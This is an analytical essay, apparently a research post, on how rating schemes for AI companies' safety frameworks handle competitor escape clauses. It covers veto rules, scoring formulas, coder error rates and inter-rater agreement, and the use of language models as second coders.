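Under the geometric mean, only three pairs of companies swap places. OpenAI overtakes Anthropic, Amazon overtakes Microsoft and NVIDIA overtakes xAI. In each pair, the company that drops has the more uneven scores. Anthropic's range from 21% to 49%, for example, while OpenAI's range from 28% to 38%. Under the power mean, OpenAI takes the lead once the exponent r falls to about 0.4, so a mild penalty for unevenness is enough to put it first. Rounding could reverse OpenAI's lead only if it lowered Anthropic's scores or raised OpenAI's in most of the eight figures.

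The minimum rule is harsher. Microsoft falls from sixth place to a tie for ninth because it scored 7% on risk identification, and xAI falls from eighth to a tie for last with Cohere.

The table shows only how sensitive a ranking is to the scoring rule. It doesn't measure the effect of an exit clause, because the dimensions mix exits with dozens of other matters. Anthropic and OpenAI both had a competitor clause, and Anthropic drops behind only because its scores are further apart.

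The level at which the rater applies the rule also matters. The four dimensions divide into 13 groups of criteria, and each of the twelve companies scores 0% on at least one group. Nine have no process for finding unknown risks, and the other three (G42, Amazon and NVIDIA) describe no oversight by a board committee or similar body. Taking the minimum or geometric mean across the groups would therefore give every company a score of zero.

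The same happens with the 65 individual criteria. Every company scores 0% on three of them, because none states the risk it will accept as a probability multiplied by a severity, justifies accepting more risk than other industries do, or promises not to interfere with outside evaluators' reports. The last two columns of the table contain a ranking only because Stelling and colleagues had already averaged the zeros with the other scores in each dimension.

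### A veto on whole frameworks

Suppose a rater vetoes escape clauses by giving 0 to any framework that refers to risk relative to competitors. Williams and colleagues list six such frameworks, all from companies in the SaferAI study. G42 would then come first with 24%, followed by xAI and NVIDIA with 16%, Magic with 11%, Naver with 10% and Cohere with 8%. Anthropic would fall from 34% to 0, below Cohere.

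The veto removes six of the top seven companies. Their scores averaged 24%, and those of the six survivors average 14%.

This happens because a competitor clause is worth drafting only for a company that has promised something burdensome. Cohere scored 0% for its policy on pausing development, so it has no pause commitment that would need an exception. xAI's many uses of "may" already give the company much of the freedom an escape clause would. A veto on the whole document therefore creates a poor incentive, because it rewards companies for leaving promises out. Anthropic could recover its 34% by deleting only the clause, which is what the rater wants. But it could also delete the clause along with most of the promises it qualifies and still score more than 0, as even a framework as thin as Cohere's would.

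The simulation is deliberately crude. OpenAI's competitor clause scored 0.3 on the exit checklist, so a veto limited to unrestricted exits would not apply to it. The list of six is also debatable because Microsoft and Amazon refer to competitors only by implication. Stelling and colleagues name Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta when they discuss such provisions. If the veto applied only to those four, Microsoft and Amazon would return to joint second with 18%, but G42 would still lead and Cohere would still rank above Anthropic.

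If the veto applies only to unrestricted exits, raters must still decide whether the power to amend a framework counts as one. Every framework provides for updates, so a rater who treats any such power as disqualifying gives every company 0 and cannot rank them.

A similar problem arises in research on consumer contracts. *RAFT* (2021), a benchmark for classifying text, includes a task on websites' terms of service. According to its instructions, coders always marked a clause letting the provider change the terms as potentially unfair, whatever conditions it contained. This rule is easy to apply consistently because nobody has to judge how strict the conditions are. But *Memory networks for consumer protection* (2020) found arbitration clauses in only 43 contracts and clauses letting the provider change the terms in 97, with 344 such clauses in total. A customer who refused every contract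 that let the provider change the terms would have refused all 97, including any that gave generous notice of changes.

The effect of a document-wide veto also depends on what counts as the document. Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, so Stelling and colleagues had to choose between it and the Responsible Scaling Policy, which they scored because it was more comprehensive. OpenAI also has two documents, and only one contains the competitor clause. If a rater vetoes whole documents, a company can protect its best promises from the veto by moving them into a separate document without an escape clause.

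### Applying the veto to each commitment

A rater can avoid most of these problems with three changes. The first is to start from a fixed list of commitments that a framework ought to contain and give 0 for any that is missing, so that silence earns nothing. The second is to let an exit lower the score only of the commitments it covers. The third is to make the reduction depend on how restricted the exit is. With n commitments on the list, the score is

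S = v₁m₁Q₁ + v₂m₂Q₂ + … + vₙmₙQₙ.

Here Qₖ is the score for the content of commitment k, or 0 if the commitment is absent, and vₖ is the commitment's weight. The weights add up to 1. The multiplier mₖ reflects the exit. A strict veto sets mₖ to 0 or 1, and a graded rule sets it to the exit factor, with or without a floor.

Suppose the list has 20 equally weighted commitments. One developer makes all 20, each with a content score of 0.7, and keeps an unrestricted exit from one of them. A second developer makes only five, each also scored 0.7, with no exits. If a rater averages only the promises each developer made and vetoes whole documents, the first developer scores 0 and the second scores 0.7. Under the new formula with a strict veto, the first scores 19 × 0.7 / 20 = 0.665 and the second scores 5 × 0.7 / 20 = 0.175.

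We can try the same repair on the SaferAI scores, which already give 0% for anything a framework fails to mention. A competitor clause lets a company relax its safeguards, but it doesn't excuse the company from publishing test results or protecting whistleblowers. We assume it covers four items: the security measures against theft, the safeguards against misuse, the standards those measures have to meet, and the pause if they fall short. Together these carry 16.9% of the total weight. In the last column, we set only these four items to 0 for the six companies that Williams and colleagues list.

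| Company | Published score (%) | Veto on the whole framework | Veto on the four items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34 | 0 | 28 |
| OpenAI | 33 | 0 | 27 |
| G42 | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| Meta | 21 | 0 | 17 |
| Google DeepMind | 20 | 0 | 15 |
| Microsoft | 18 | 0 | 14 |
| Amazon | 18 | 0 | 12 |
| xAI | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| NVIDIA | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Magic | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| Naver | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Cohere | 8 | 8 | 8 |

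Anthropic is first again and Cohere last, but the escape clauses lower Anthropic's score by 6.3 points, compared with at most 2.9 in the original scoring. Google DeepMind falls behind xAI and NVIDIA.

Amazon's loss of a third of its score seems unfair, because it had the most detailed security measures of all twelve companies and its framework leaves unclear whether it compares its models with rivals' models at all. Grading the exits would help. OpenAI scores 0.3 on the checklist, and using that as a plain exit factor would reduce its loss from 6.7 points to 4.7 and leave it with 28.6%. Anthropic's 2024 clause earns perhaps 0.2, with half a mark for its trigger and half for the promise to acknowledge the overall risk, which would leave Anthropic with 29.2%.

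The repair depends on a rater's judgment about which commitments an exit covers, and another rater might reasonably have chosen three items or six. An amendment power covers everything in the document, so it is still better to grade it separately.

The fixed list also needs a rule for commitments that do not apply. Wang and colleagues gave full marks in such cases, which is partly why 14 of their 16 companies scored 100% for tracing AI-generated images and sound. Giving 0 to a company whose models produce neither would be just as wrong, since it has nothing to trace. It seems better to leave the item out for that company and divide its weight among the other items. A company whose models do produce images or sound, but which says nothing about tracing them, should get 0. Wang and colleagues suggest dealing with this earlier, by writing commitments for particular kinds of company.

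### What a coding mistake costs

All of these calculations assume that raters read the texts correctly, which matters most under a veto.

Take a framework with 20 commitments and no exits at all. A coder who wrongly sees an exit in any given commitment 5% of the time will veto the whole framework by mistake with probability

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%.

Requiring two coders to flag the same commitment reduces the chance of a false veto to about 5% (1 − 0.9975²⁰) if their mistakes are independent, since both then wrongly flag a given commitment only 0.25% of the time. But it also makes real exits easier to miss. If each coder catches 80% of them, both catch only 64% (0.8²). The table adds two other arrangements, with the same error rates and independence assumption.

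| Who has to flag an exit | Chance of a false veto on a clean framework | Chance of catching a real exit |
|---|---|---|
| One coder | 64% | 80% |
| Both of two coders | 5% | 64% |
| Either of two coders | 87% | 96% |
| At least two of three coders | 14% | 90% |

Three coders look like the best compromise, if a rater can afford them.

The level at which the veto applies matters even more than the number of coders. With one coder and 20 commitments, we should expect an average of one false flag per framework. If a framework's correct score is 0.60, a document-wide veto lowers it by 0.38 on average. A veto on single commitments lowers it by a twentieth for each false flag, or 0.03 on average, though about 7.5% of frameworks get three or more false flags and lose more. Under the additive rule, with the exit as one of four equal components in each commitment, a false flag lowers the score by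 0.25/20 = 0.0125.

Ordinary scoring mistakes affect the overall score in a similar way. Suppose a rater gave Microsoft 50% instead of 25% for covering the main known risks, which is one step up at that point on SaferAI's scale. Its risk identification score would rise from 7% to 12%. Its average would rise by 1.25 points, its geometric mean by 2.3 and its minimum by 5. The stricter rules magnify a mistake most when it affects a company's weakest dimension, which also matters most for its rank.

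Even under the additive rule, one step on either of the two heaviest criteria is worth 1.25 points, more than Anthropic's lead over OpenAI.

### How often coders agree

The 5% error rate was an assumption. No one seems to have published a measurement of how well coders agree about exit clauses in AI safety frameworks, so we have to rely on measurements from similar tasks.

Stelling and colleagues admit that the line between "partially addressed", worth 25%, and "moderately addressed", worth 50%, is not always clear. Their reviewers revised the scores until few disagreements remained, and they published the quotation and reasoning behind each one. Readers can therefore challenge any score, but they can't tell from this how far apart the researchers were at the start. The reviewers were checking a colleague's scores, so they were probably less independent than the coders in the table.

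The two people who scored companies for Wang and colleagues did work separately, and they agreed on 75.6% of the items. Ambiguous wording in the commitments was a main source of disagreement. If both coders were equally accurate and their mistakes independent, each with an error rate ε, they would agree with probability

(1 − ε)² + ε² = 0.756,

which gives ε of about 14%. At that rate, one coder would wrongly veto a clean framework of 20 commitments 95% of the time, and two coders who had to agree would still do so 33% of the time. The items concerned what companies had disclosed about their conduct, so the figure may not carry over to exit clauses. It does suggest that 5% is optimistic for texts this vague.

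Raw agreement can flatter coders, because two people who guessed would also agree fairly often. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. About 53% of the final answers in the study by Wang and colleagues were yes. If each coder said yes about that often, they would agree 50% of the time by chance, so kappa was roughly 0.51.

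Law students agreed with each other about as well on difficult parts of privacy policies. *Jurisdiction as Structural Barrier* (2026) cites an earlier project in which three law students annotated policies separately with a shared codebook. Their Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two coders, was as low as 0.49 for ambiguous categories.

More experienced readers may not agree with each other more. *Better Call GPT, Comparing Large Language Models Against Lawyers* (2024) measured how consistently legal staff spotted issues in contracts, using Cronbach's alpha, which reaches 1 when everyone's answers match. Senior lawyers scored lowest, at 0.72, and junior lawyers scored 0.77. Staff at legal outsourcing firms scored 1, though they could all have missed the same issue. The figure for everyone together was 0.92, but alpha tends to rise with the number of raters, so this is weaker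 evidence of consensus than it looks.

The one disagreement about an actual competitor clause concerns Google DeepMind's framework. Stelling and colleagues write that the February 2025 version had no provision for justifying decisions by risk relative to competitors, and that the September version introduced one. Williams and colleagues found a broad provision in the February version and a narrower one in the September version. Both teams read the February text carefully, but they may have been looking for slightly different things. A rater who used a document-wide veto would give that text 0 on Williams and colleagues' reading and its full score on Stelling and colleagues' reading.

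### Language models as second coders

Hiring several lawyers to read every new framework is expensive, so raters will be tempted to use language models. *Jurisdiction as Structural Barrier* reports a Fleiss' kappa of 0.858 for three models from different companies classifying privacy policies, far above the students' worst result. It warns against treating this as agreement among independent experts, because the models probably share much of their training data and may share blind spots in legal text.

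*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) supports the warning. It found that when two models are both wrong, they often give the same answer, and that more accurate models do so more often. Two older models with no publicly known connection gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested models on legal questions. Models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of them, but a majority vote doesn't show which model is right.

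Shared mistakes undo much of the benefit of a second coder. If each coder wrongly flags a commitment with probability p, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, both flag it wrongly with probability

p² + ρp(1 − p).

With p = 5% and ρ = 0.5, the chance that both coders wrongly find an exit in the same commitment is 2.6% instead of 0.25%, and the chance of at least one false veto across 20 commitments rises from 5% to 41%. The same correlation would make real exits a little easier to catch, with both coders finding 72% instead of 64%, but that gain doesn't justify the extra false vetoes. The formula also applies to human coders, since two lawyers who trained in the same office, or who both find the same sentence confusing, are not independent either.

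Models also have trouble with the size of a score. *Automated Analysis of Global AI Safety Initiatives* (2026) compared models' and people's scores for how closely AI safety documents matched on each topic. The human scores were mostly close together, but the models' scores differed from them by an average of 1 to 2 points on a five-point scale, perhaps because the models had no worked examples or detailed scoring guide. If a model misjudged an exit score by a similar share of the scale, 0.2 to 0.4, Commitment A's score would change by 0.05 to 0.10 under equal-weight addition and by 0.17 to 0.35 under the plain exit factor. Better instructions might reduce the error, but for now it seems wiser to have models find possible exits and people grade them.

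### Exits in definitions and footnotes

Software can already find obvious escape clauses. *CLAUDETTE* (2018) describes a tool that highlights suspicious sentences in terms of service and labels the likely problem, such as a provider's power to change the terms at its discretion. Safety frameworks word their amendment powers in much the same way, so a similar tool should find most of them.

It would have more trouble with an exit that is part of a definition, such as the comparison with rivals in Meta's critical threshold, where no sentence gives Meta permission to do anything. Stelling and colleagues criticised the comparison, but Meta's thresholds still earned 50% for their qualitative definition, the joint highest mark.

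Anthropic's policy of May 2025 had a less visible example. Its standard for safeguards was that attackers should be highly unlikely to obtain information that greatly increases their ability to cause catastrophic harm "relative to other available tools". If those tools include rivals' unprotected models, the release of such a model would have made the standard easier to meet, and Anthropic would not have needed its competitor clause. Anthropic might have read the phrase more narrowly. A coder can't tell from the sentence alone, and would have to look for a definition of "tools" or record the wording as ambiguous.

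Footnotes, appendices and companion documents cause a simpler problem, because a coder who works from a list of extracted commitments never sees them. A safety framework could make a firm promise on page 2 and qualify it in a note on page 20. The full title of *Jurisdiction as Structural Barrier* raises the same concern about privacy policies, whose organisation may make important disclosures less visible.

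Requiring two coders to flag an exit before the veto applies can reward companies for hiding it. Suppose each coder independently finds 80% of plainly labelled exits but only 40% of those inside definitions. Both would flag 64% of the labelled exits and 16% of the hidden ones. OpenAI, which put its clause under a heading about marginal risk, would be four times as likely to lose its score as a company that wrote the same exit into a definition.

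Separating the search from the grading reduces this advantage. In the search, a passage is flagged if either coder marks it as an exit, which finds 96% of the labelled exits and 64% of the hidden ones. If each coder has a false alarm rate of 5%, the search also produces about two false alarms in a framework of 20 commitments. The coders then discuss each flagged passage, decide whether it is an exit and grade its restrictions. If the discussion dismisses nine out of ten false alarms and keeps nine out of ten real exits, the rater catches 86% of the labelled exits and 58% of the hidden ones.

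A rater has to search the whole text, especially if it grades a framework by its least restricted exit. The consumer contracts in *Memory networks for consumer protection* that allowed unilateral changes averaged 3.5 such clauses each. A coder who catches 80% of clauses will almost certainly find at least one of four, but will find all four only 41% of the time, and a missed clause may be the loosest. The rater should therefore publish the wording and location of every exit it graded, so that an employee, journalist or rival who knows of another can point it out.
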